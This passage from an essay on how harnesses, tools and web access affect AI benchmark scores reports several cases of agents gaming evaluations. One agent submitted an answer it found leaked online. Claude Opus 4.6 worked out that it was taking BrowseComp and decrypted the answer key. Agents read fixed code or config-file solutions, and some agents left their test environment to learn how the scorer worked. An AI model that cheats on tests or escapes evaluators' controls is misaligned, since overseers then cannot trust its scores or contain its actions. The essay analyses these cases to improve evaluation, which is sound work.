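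(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches one as N grows, so a/s sets the ceiling. In the example, the ceiling is 0.009/0.0585, or about 15%. If 30% of attempts were right, the same verifier would have a ceiling of 89%, so its performance on easy problems is a poor guide to its performance on hard ones. Cutting false acceptances from 5% to 0.5% would raise the ceiling on the hard problem from 15% to 65%.

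Real judges can be much worse than the one in the example. Iyengar examined eight language models that had judged answers to MATH-500. On average, a judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Consulting more judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges changed the final score by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA's science questions, nine calls raised the score by up to 4.8 points.

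Test suites also pass some wrong programs, and they pass a larger share of them when the model is better. Iyengar checked programs written for HumanEval, the Python problems from Chen and colleagues, against a later and more thorough set of tests. The original tests had passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model presumably handles the obvious cases and fails on rare ones, which a short test suite is likely to miss.

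Even so, a good judging setup can recover most of the coverage. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, make eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. Language-model critics read each proposed fix and could reject it. Other model calls then compared the surviving fixes in pairs, and the fix that won the most comparisons was selected. None of the judges saw the benchmark's hidden tests.

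A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and 79.0% of the tasks had at least one correct fix among eight attempts. The selected fix was correct on 76.4%, so selection achieved 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt. Most of the tasks it still missed had no correct fix among the eight. With sixteen attempts, the share of tasks with at least one correct fix rose only to 79.2%.

The judge's information also matters. With a different model's attempts, Sunkaraneni and colleagues let the judge look through the project's code as well as the proposed fixes. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6% on the same attempts. They also found cases where the judge chose so poorly that selection lowered the score.

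Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and judges. It estimates how reliable each one is, mostly from how often they agree, and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. With 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 68.4% for the first answer, 72.2% for a majority vote, 87.7% for Weaver and 91.9% for a perfect selector. Choosing by the plain average score of ten highly ranked reward models gave only 69.1%, so most of the benefit came from the weighting.

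That result may not carry over to other questions. When Iyengar used Weaver's published scores to choose among answers by an older Llama model, the scores did very well on MATH-500 but reached only about 43% on a larger set of GPQA questions. A single call to a randomly chosen judge did better on those questions, at 46% to 49%. A user therefore has to test a judge on the kind of work it will judge.

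### Fresh retries and retries with feedback

Each of these attempts started without any information from the others. A harness can also give the model feedback on what went wrong and let it try again. The score then depends partly on how much the feedback reveals about the answer.

Telling a model that its answer to a four-option question is wrong rules out one option. A model that guesses at random but never repeats a rejected option is certain to be right by the fourth try, while four independent guesses would include the right answer 68% of the time. In the sixteen-queens task, the answer can't be larger than the ordinary puzzle's count of 14,772,512. If the grader replied "too high" or "too low", the model could find the answer in at most 24 guesses by halving the range each time, without any knowledge of chess or programming. A coding grader that prints a failed test with its expected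 output reveals the answer for that case, and the model can copy it into the program without fixing the fault.

Programmers can get feedback from a compiler or from tests they already have, so a score obtained with that feedback is a reasonable estimate of what their own workflow can do. If the feedback comes from the hidden answer key, the score estimates a result that no user can reproduce on a new task.

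Fresh retries can also use the answer key. If the harness restarts the model until the grader accepts an answer, the model learns nothing from its failures, but the grader has selected the answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows how much this kind of selection can raise a score. OpenAI entered a version of its o1 model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, under a limit of 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many programs and chose which to submit using the contest's public tests, tests it had written itself and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, whereas submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection by the system, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, because the contest's grader could now select the programs that worked.

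### The Grok 3 charts

In February 2025, a chart that mixed majority-vote scores with single-attempt scores caused a public dispute. xAI was launching Grok 3 and a smaller model, Grok 3 mini, and its charts included results on that month's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% for Grok 3 with the "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", which means the model answered each question 64 times and its most common answer counted.

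Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures. An OpenAI employee objected on X that xAI was comparing these scores with a single-attempt score for o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting.

| Model | AIME 2025, single attempt | AIME 2025, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not shown |

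Both Grok models score higher than o3-mini-high when they use voting across attempts, but lower on single attempts. xAI also published its single-attempt scores, so a careful reader could find them. However, voting raised Grok 3's score by 16 points, and the charts didn't show how much it would have raised o3-mini-high's.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's own practice. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, its charts did show single-attempt scores as solid bars and the result of a 64-sample vote as a shaded extension. On the 2024 AIME, the vote raised o1's score from 74% to 83%. However, OpenAI was comparing its own models, and its table gave both scores for each. Data Phoenix adds that OpenAI's later charts for o3-mini used the vote for the older model, o1, to show that o3-mini-high could beat it with a single attempt. OpenAI's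 practice is therefore a precedent for showing the result of a vote, but not for using it to rank Grok 3 above a rival that had only one attempt.

The dispute was about one exam and doesn't show that Grok 3 was a weak model. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini-high without any extra computation on the previous year's AIME, on GPQA and on a programming benchmark. Customers can also use a 64-sample vote, since it needs no answer key, although it costs about 64 times as much as a single attempt. Others in the dispute pointed out that comparing even two single-attempt scores may be unfair if one model did far more computing before it answered.

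### Products that run several attempts at once

Some products now make several attempts and choose which answer to return. xAI sold its next model, Grok 4, for $30 a month, and for $300 it sold Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same question and returns one answer. Scientific American reported their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult expert questions. Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them, and Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%. In *Grok 4 Various Things*, Mowshowitz describes Grok 4 Heavy as best-of-k, meaning it makes k attempts and submits the best.

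When a product makes several attempts in parallel and returns one answer, there is a good case for counting that answer as one attempt. The customer asks once and gets one answer, and the product has to choose it without the answer key, so a bad choice lowers the score. An ordinary reasoning model may also try several approaches one after another before it answers, and nobody counts those as separate attempts. It would be odd if doing the same work in parallel changed the count.

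The argument against calling this result pass@1 is that the underlying model has had several chances. Another company's model that was run only once might gain just as much from the same treatment. If a chart labels both results pass@1, readers will credit the model with an improvement that came from the harness and a larger budget. They can't correct for this unless the company says how many agents ran and how it combined their work.

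Both sides are right, but about different claims, because the answer is one attempt by the product and several by the model. A customer deciding whether to pay for the Heavy version can compare its 44.4% directly with the 38.6% that Grok 4 scored with tools, since both scores come from asking a product each question once. To find out whether Grok 4 is a better model than a competitor's, an evaluator would have to run each model once per question, or give the competitor's model as many parallel attempts as Heavy gets and choose between them in the same way.

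## Code execution: what a model no longer has to do itself

Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 25.4% to 38.6% with tools and no extra attempts. A code interpreter is the easiest tool to study because it brings in no outside facts. Its output depends only on the program the model writes and the files in the task.

Take a contest-style counting problem: how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 20 have a sum divisible by 5? (The empty subset counts, with a sum of 0.) A model with an interpreter can answer by outputting a tool call that contains this program:

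```python
from itertools import combinations
count = 0
for size in range(21):
    for subset in combinations(range(1, 21), size):
        if sum(subset) % 5 == 0:
            count += 1
print(count)
```

The harness runs the program under a time limit in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage. As in the Codex loop, it adds the program's printed output, in this case 209728, to the prompt before the model writes its answer.

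The harness returns only the text the program prints, or an error message if the program has a typing error. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found that code that fails to run can still lead to a right answer, because the error makes the model revise its work. Code that runs but contains a logical mistake can do more harm. In Python, range(1, 20) stops at 19, so a model that used it in the fourth line would get 104864 and no sign of a mistake.

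### One problem, solved by argument and by program

Without code, the solver needs an idea. The solver can split the numbers into the blocks 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20. For any subset that contains some but not all of the numbers in at least one block, the solver finds the first such block and replaces each chosen number in it with the next one up, or with the block's first number if the chosen number is the last. Each replacement adds 1 to the sum or subtracts 4, which has the same effect on the remainder after division by 5.

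If the subset has j numbers from that block, where j is 1, 2, 3 or 4, one shift changes the remainder by j. Repeating the shift produces a cycle of five subsets with five different remainders, so exactly one of the five has a sum divisible by 5. The only subsets outside these cycles are the 2^4 = 16 that contain all or none of each block, and all their sums are divisible by 5. The answer is (2^20 − 16)/5 + 16 = 209,728.

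A model that produces this argument has worked out why the count is slightly more than a fifth of all subsets, and the same reasoning works for the numbers 1 to 2,000. Writing the program only requires understanding the question and translating it into code correctly. That program would never finish with 2,000 numbers, but a better one could keep five running totals, one for each remainder, and update them for each new number. Code therefore removes the need for insight when there are only 20 numbers, but it doesn't always do so. A grader that checks only the final number gives the argument and both programs the same mark.

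Code can help with this problem in three ways:

- **Exact arithmetic.** For the numbers 1 to 2,000, the argument gives (2^2000 − 2^400)/5 + 2^400. A model that has got this far still has to write out a number with 602 digits, which takes Python one line.
- **Exhaustive search.** The program above tries all 1,048,576 subsets, so the model doesn't need the idea of blocks.
- **Checking a guess.** A model might assume that a fifth of the subsets qualify and round 209,715.2 to 209,715. If it first tests that assumption on the numbers 1 to 5, it gets 8 subsets where it expected 6.4. For 1 to 10, it gets 208 where it expected 204.8. The excess has doubled from 1.6 to 3.2, and if it keeps doubling with each block it reaches 12.8 at 20 numbers, which gives the right answer without any explanation of why.

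How much code helps depends on the type of problem. Of the four types that *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* compared, geometry gained very little.

### More problems, or shorter solutions?

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, asked whether an interpreter lets a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. They prove that adding a deterministic tool, such as an interpreter, strictly enlarges the model's support, which is the set of outputs it has a non-zero chance of generating in response to a prompt. Earlier work, on one side of the debate about pass@256, had argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only changes the probabilities of outputs already in the support.

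We can infer little about test scores from this result alone, because a model that picks digits at random also has a non-zero chance of writing 209728. Lin and Xu also prove a more practical version, based on what a model has a realistic chance of producing.

Their other argument is about length. In principle, a model could work through the program by hand, writing down each subset and its sum. At ten tokens per subset, that would take more than ten million tokens, while the program takes fewer than a hundred. If the model had unlimited tokens and made no mistakes, code would only make this solution shorter. But every real test limits tokens, so a much shorter solution can determine whether the model solves a problem. For benchmark scores, the two descriptions are therefore largely equivalent.

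### The same models with and without tools

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) gives scores with and without tools for that model and two earlier ones. Each cell below shows the score without tools first.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 60.9% → 65.0% | 57.8% → 63.8% | 56.6% → 63.6% |
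| Chartography | 42.6% → 86.2% | 36.6% → 84.2% | 29.6% → 83.0% |
| BenchCAD | 0.437 → 0.843 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.366 → 0.821 |
| GDP.pdf | 85.4% → 85.1% | 82.7% → 87.1% | 83.4% → 85.5% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the tools included web search as well as code execution, so the gains can't be credited to code alone. Web access and code execution can also be hard to separate. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model with an unrestricted tool for fetching web pages could run its own JavaScript through outside websites, so Anthropic restricted the tool.

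The other three benchmarks come much closer to isolating the effect of code execution. The model had a sandbox with the task's files and standard programming libraries, plus a tool for cropping images. Chartography tests reading specialised charts, such as wind roses and candlestick charts. With code, the model can enlarge part of the image and analyse it, and Fable 5.1's score doubled.

In BenchCAD, the model receives pictures of a machine part from several angles and writes a program that builds the same shape. The score is the volume the two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. A model without tools submits its program before running it, while a model with tools can first build the shape, compare it with the pictures and correct the program. This checking and correcting is the third kind of gain in the counting problem.

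Tools also change how the models compare. On Chartography, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 13 points without tools and by 3 with them. On BenchCAD, Fable 5 and Opus 5 are almost level without tools, but Opus 5 is far ahead with them. The scores with tools therefore partly measure how well each model uses code, which the scores without tools would not have predicted.

The gain in mathematics was small. ArXivMath consists of questions with a single final answer, drawn from the abstracts of recent research papers. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, or 179 and 184 correct answers out of 196 (four runs at each of 49 problems). That difference is too small to establish that the tools helped. The model had little room to improve, and Anthropic could not rule out that some of the abstracts were in its training data.

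A weaker model may gain more from tools. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, an index of published scores, reproduces DeepSeek's own results for its V4-Pro-0813 model on Humanity's Last Exam, which are 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. The model trails Fable 5.1 by 18 points without tools and by 5 with them. DeepSeek does not say which tools it used, so its harness may account for some of the difference.

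Not every company publishes scores both with and without tools. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, lists 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools but gives no score without them. It also lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, without saying whether the model had tools. The BenchCAD row doesn't mention tools either, and lists 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 84.3% for Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 figure matches Anthropic's result with tools, which is nearly twice the model's score without them, so the missing label could mislead readers.

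### When tools lower the score

The 0.3-point drop for Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf is too small to mean much on a test of 100 tasks, but there have been larger drops on other tests. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems on the same mathematics problems with and without code execution. GPT-5.4 fell from 68.4% to 60.0% on 500 problems from Omni-MATH, and Qwen3-32B fell from 96.8% to 88.0% on MATH. Some systems improved, such as Qwen3-4B, which rose from 30.8% to 35.8% on Omni-MATH.

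The team's explanation is that code helps only if the model first turns the problem into a correct program. They also found that models tended to generate less text with the interpreter on MATH and Omni-MATH. Short programs seem to have replaced some of the written reasoning, and accuracy did not improve. This would fit the drop in GPT-5.4's score, though the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

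Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tried to find where such losses come from. They call the loss of accuracy that comes from the process of calling tools the "tool-use tax". Their main test used the GSM8K word problems, with distracting text added to most versions, and the only tool was a calculator. They started with a model that reasons in writing and added one part of the tool-calling process at a time:

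| What the model had | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no tool | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-calling prompt format, still no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Dummy calculator that returns no result | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

The difference between the first and last rows is the sum of three steps:

total change = cost of the format + cost of the calling protocol + gain from execution

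For GPT-4.1-mini, this is −4.0 − 37.9 + 27.8, or about −14.1 points. The working calculator was much better than the dummy, but all three models would have done better with no calculator.

The total effect is more convincing than its split into a loss from the calling protocol and a gain from execution. A model that relies on a dummy calculator loses accuracy both because of the protocol and because the calculator doesn't work. The 37.9 points therefore probably overstate the loss from the protocol, and the 27.8 points overstate the gain from execution by the same amount. The gap was even larger on the original questions, which don't include the distracting text. GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% on them with written reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator, so the distracting text doesn't explain the loss.

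When the researchers had the calculator return the correct final answer whatever the model typed in, GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 82.2%, below its score with no tool, so bad arithmetic was not the whole problem. With the working calculator, the model most often failed by stopping before it had made enough successful calculations to finish the problem.

The gain from execution also came mostly from arithmetic the models could already do. Zhang and colleagues took the questions that each model got right with the working calculator but wrong with the dummy, and found that the model could solve 90% to 95% of them with no tool, depending on the model. On these problems, the calling process also introduced new mistakes.

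Changing the harness can recover part of the loss. The team added a step in which the model reviewed each result, and a check that could send it back for another calculation when it tried to finish. Together these raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 74.9% on a separate set of questions, still about 8 points below its score with written reasoning alone.

These are small models doing easy arithmetic, so we can't infer much from the size of the loss about a current model with a full interpreter. Fable 5.1's results on Chartography and BenchCAD show how much a tool can add when the model can't easily do the same work itself. But a model won't necessarily score at least as high with tools as without them.

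The cost of using tools also varies between agents. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compared the cost of running coding agents on SWE-bench with their usual tools and with only a tool that runs code. The restriction cut the cost for Codex by 19.9%. It raised the cost for Claude by 14.4% because editing files through code caused extra trouble on hard or failed tasks, though this increase was not statistically significant.

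### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean also processes code that the model writes, but it checks whether that code is a valid proof. In the counting problem, a model might conjecture that the count for the numbers 1 to 5m is (2^(5m) − 2^m)/5 + 2^m. A Python program can confirm this for particular values of m, but checking individual values can't prove it for every m.

To prove it in Lean, the model writes the claim and a proof in Lean's formal language, and the harness runs the checker. If a step doesn't follow, the checker returns an error that identifies the step and usually what remains to be proved. For example, it might reject the statement that the five shifted subsets are all different, even though a phrase might be enough to justify it in a written proof. The model adds the missing argument and resubmits the proof until the checker accepts all of it or the budget runs out.

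A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers can end up accepting mostly wrong answers when right ones are rare. A sound proof checker avoids this problem because it doesn't accept invalid proofs, so extra attempts can only help. Users can also run it on new problems, since it needs no answer key. But it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement the model wrote. If the model's formal version of the counting problem left out the empty subset, Lean could accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, though the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

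Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives an example of how large such work can be. In pre-release testing, the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a form that a computer can check. Andrew Wiles had already proved in the 1990s that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. The result is therefore evidence that the model can fill in every detail of a very long known argument, not that it could have discovered the argument. In a cold run, the model would have to write the entire formal proof without a single error and without having any of it checked along the way.

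## Web access: working out an answer or finding it

A search engine, unlike a code interpreter, returns what other people have written, which can range from a useful fact to the answer itself. The table lists five things a search might return for the question about subsets of the numbers 1 to 20.

| What the search returns | For the subset question | What a correct answer then shows |
|---|---|---|
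| A background fact | A set of 20 numbers has 2^20 subsets | The model can solve the problem |
| A method | A guide to counting subsets by the remainder of their sum | The model can choose a suitable method and apply it |
| A solved near-duplicate | A full solution for the numbers 1 to 2,000 | The model can follow a solution and adapt it |
| The solution itself | A forum post that solves this exact question | The model can find a solution and recognise that it fits |
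| The benchmark's answer key | A file that lists the question next to "209728" | The model can find the file |

The grader receives 209728 in every case, but the model does less of the reasoning in each successive row. The first four cases also come up in ordinary use, where people usually don't mind whether the model worked out the answer or found it. An answer key exists only because someone turned the question into a test item, so finding it is almost no evidence of how the model would do on a new question.

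Whether finding the solution online spoils a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rules out information that the test's designers didn't intend to allow and that people wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. SWE-bench, for example, uses old bugs to imitate the work of a programmer facing a new one. That programmer can read the documentation but can't look up a future version of the code in which the bug is already fixed.

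### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced the results of a literature search as if they were mathematical discoveries. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many still unsolved, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew. After a modest first post, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president of science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

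Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

OpenAI described the method a month later in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). For each problem the site listed as open, researchers gave GPT-5 a link or screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, regardless of the listed status. The mistake was in the announcement, since GPT-5 had followed its instructions.

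The finds were still useful, because a mathematician could otherwise spend months on a problem that someone has already solved. They were also hard to make, because the site's problem numbers date from early 2024 and don't appear in older papers, so the model had to recognise the same problem in another author's wording. Mathematicians usually do this by following long chains of references or guessing the right search phrase. Bloom thought GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough" without describing it as something else.

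Later counts also combined answers the AI worked out with answers it found. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a study in which a system based on Google's Gemini worked on 700 problems from the same site. The study classed 13 as addressed, but the system produced seemingly new solutions to only five and found solutions to the other eight in the literature. The survey warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include those eight and because nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open.

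A model can also write a proof for a problem that someone has already solved. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro was thought to have produced new results on several problems, but one of them, problem 397, had been a question on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems solved problem 728 in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a search found no earlier solution, but adds that no search can rule one out.

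### Questions tested on people with web access

One way to keep a model from searching for an answer instead of working it out is to write questions whose answers are hard to look up. GPQA, whose full name includes "Google-proof", takes this approach. It is the source of the 198 Diamond questions that Epoch AI used to compare test programs. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions, and the benchmark's creators then tested them on people.

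*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34% with unrestricted web access, when guessing would give 25%. They spent more than 30 minutes on a question on average. People who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later judged to be flawed. The non-experts could presumably find background facts and descriptions of methods, but could rarely turn these into an answer.

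The human non-experts were therefore tested with web access before models were. A model that takes GPQA in a cold run doesn't have that access, which makes a high score more impressive. However, the creators kept a question for GPQA Diamond only if both experts got it right and most of the non-experts got it wrong. That selection lowers the non-experts' score on Diamond, so their 34% is not a baseline for it.

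The human test also shows only what people could find when it was run. The questions and their answers have since spread across the web, so a search today can return the answer key.

### How often agents find the benchmark

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) measured how often search agents find a benchmark's questions or answers on the web during the test, which they call search-time contamination. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They logged every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any of the pages was on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and had the benchmark's name in its address.

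The agents retrieved a page containing the leaked answer for about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the leaked one and submitted the leaked one.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the Hugging Face copies raised the total score by only about half a point, because they affected so few questions. The team points out that o3 led o4-mini on this benchmark by 2.2 points, so even a small leak could matter when two models are close.

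The team also tested what the rest of the web contributed. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and blocking Hugging Face removed little of that gain. When the agents could use only pages from before the benchmark's release, they scored lower than with the full web but still well above their results without search. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from pages that couldn't be copies of the benchmark, although they may include sources that the question writers used. The date filter relies on each page's recorded date, so some newer pages may have got through.

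On GPQA, scores hardly changed under any of these conditions. The agents could answer most of the questions without the web, and web access helped them only slightly, as it had the human non-experts.

These rates are lower bounds for the Perplexity agents because the check missed copies on other sites. They also don't apply to other agents. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The amount of leakage can therefore change with the search tool even if the model stays the same.

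### Seeing the answer and gaining from it

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the contents of the pages as well as their addresses. They distinguished three kinds of leak: a search result that only points to a benchmark's pages, a page that contains the question without its answer, and a page that contains both. In their main tests, they ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions.

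The rate of full leaks varied widely across question sets. The agent opened a page with the answer for 24% of questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams and appear on many exam-preparation sites, but for under 1% in MedXpertQA, a newer set. Search results that only pointed to a benchmark did not reliably help. The agent did better on questions with such results in four sets and worse in the other two.

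Search raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%. Based on the paper's breakdown, the agent still scored about 85% on questions where it found no page with the answer. Finding such pages therefore probably explains only part of the gain, though the questions without one may have been easier than the rest.

The paper's headline figure, that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, is less well supported than it appears. It seems to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the subset where no search result pointed to a benchmark. That gap could partly reflect differences between the two sets of questions. The team detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149, and those three could add at most two points to the score.

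Gemini Deep Research is the clearest example of why the leak rate and its effect on the score should be measured separately. For 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, it visited pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it. The leak could hardly raise the score because the model could already answer nearly all the questions. On a harder test, the same leak rate could have made most of the score meaningless.

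An agent can also reach the web without a search tool if its sandbox has an internet connection. CAISI let agents go online during SWE-bench Verified to install software, and in two runs o3 used the connection to read a newer version of the code with the bug already fixed. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 found published solutions in three runs and o3 in one. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman estimate that agents succeeded this way in at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 0.3% on Cybench. These rates are too low to change most comparisons between models.

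### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

BrowseComp tests searching, with 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. It is therefore legitimate for a model to get an answer from an ordinary web page, but not from the benchmark's own answer key, which is online in encrypted form.

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before, after a better check of the logs found answers taken from benchmark materials. The summary *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reports 11 such answers in a setup where several agents worked together. Most came from ordinary leaks, such as papers and blog posts that contained an answer.

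In two other cases, the model suspected that it was being tested, though it had not been told so. It worked out that the test was BrowseComp, then found and decrypted the answer key. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that, to its knowledge, nobody had documented such a case before. The two runs are evidence of considerable skill at research and programming, but their answers don't show that the model could find the facts BrowseComp asks about.

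Anthropic corrected the scores in two ways. For the multi-agent setup, it blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions. The model got eight right without the leaks, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the best single-agent result, the new check found three more cases. Anthropic marked those answers wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

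The method used to correct for leaked answers can affect the score more than the leak itself. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong in the first case, the score would have been 85.94%, which is too low because the model could evidently find most of the answers legitimately. Rerunning the questions gives a better estimate of the score without leaks, provided the new blocklist covers every copy. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, only five of 11 answers were still correct on the second run, and Anthropic lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

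### Defences and how they fail

A blocklist names sites or pages that the harness will not search or open. It stops only the copies of a benchmark that someone has found, and new ones keep appearing. Agents also create new pages when they search. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post about the BrowseComp case, explains that some commercial websites automatically turn each search query into a permanent public page. These pages may not contain answers, but they can pass one agent's guesses on to the next. A longer blocklist can also exclude too much, since blocking all of Hugging Face removes legitimate information along with the benchmarks.

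A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that AI developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training data. It doesn't stop a model from reading the files during a search unless the harness rejects pages that contain the string. It also works only if everyone who copies the files keeps the string, and Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the string removed. Both benchmarks require users to request access on Hugging Face, but anyone with access can upload an open copy.

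Keeping the questions private protects against copies of them, but their sources may still be public. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a private set of genetics questions written from published case reports. A model can find the reports, or remember them from training, without having seen the questions.

Restricting searches to trusted sources has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, an index of medical papers. It had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions but a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Private questions may not stay private either, since an agent may publish one by typing it into a public website.

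Evaluators can review logs after the run to look for leaks. For Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a blocklist and then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read every transcript and flag suspected leaks. Staff checked the flagged transcripts and marked the answers as incorrect where they confirmed a leak. A later version of the check found three cases that the first had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

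The detector that Wang and colleagues used missed cases too, catching 83% of the leaks that people had identified on one of the medical sets. Log review also requires a full log, but many commercial research agents give customers only a report and a list of the pages they used. An outsider can check those pages for answers but can't see how the agent used them.

Evaluators can also tell the model not to look for the benchmark. Hamin and Edelman recommend clear rules in the prompt, since an agent that has only been asked for the right answer breaks no instruction by looking it up. Angulo and colleagues don't count such rules as a safeguard, because the test would then depend on the model obeying them. A rule makes it clear what counts as cheating, but the evaluator still needs a separate way to check whether the model followed it.

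An offline snapshot gives the most control. The evaluator saves a large collection of web pages, removes any that contain the benchmark, and lets the agents search only that collection. Every model then searches the same pages, and another team can repeat the test a year later. But if the evaluator misses a page that contains the benchmark, that page is available in every run. The collection also becomes outdated, and since it is much smaller than the web, it may be easier to search.

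Cutting the connection doesn't help if the answer is already inside the test environment. CAISI discovered that agents had taken a Cybench solution from a configuration file they could open. Isolation can also fail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation had left their test environment, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the boundary of the test environment separately, because an agent that has broken out may also have altered its own log.

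## Memory between steps: one model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Every page an agent reads and every program result it receives takes up room in the context window. A long enough task produces more text than the window holds, and the harness then has to leave some of it out.

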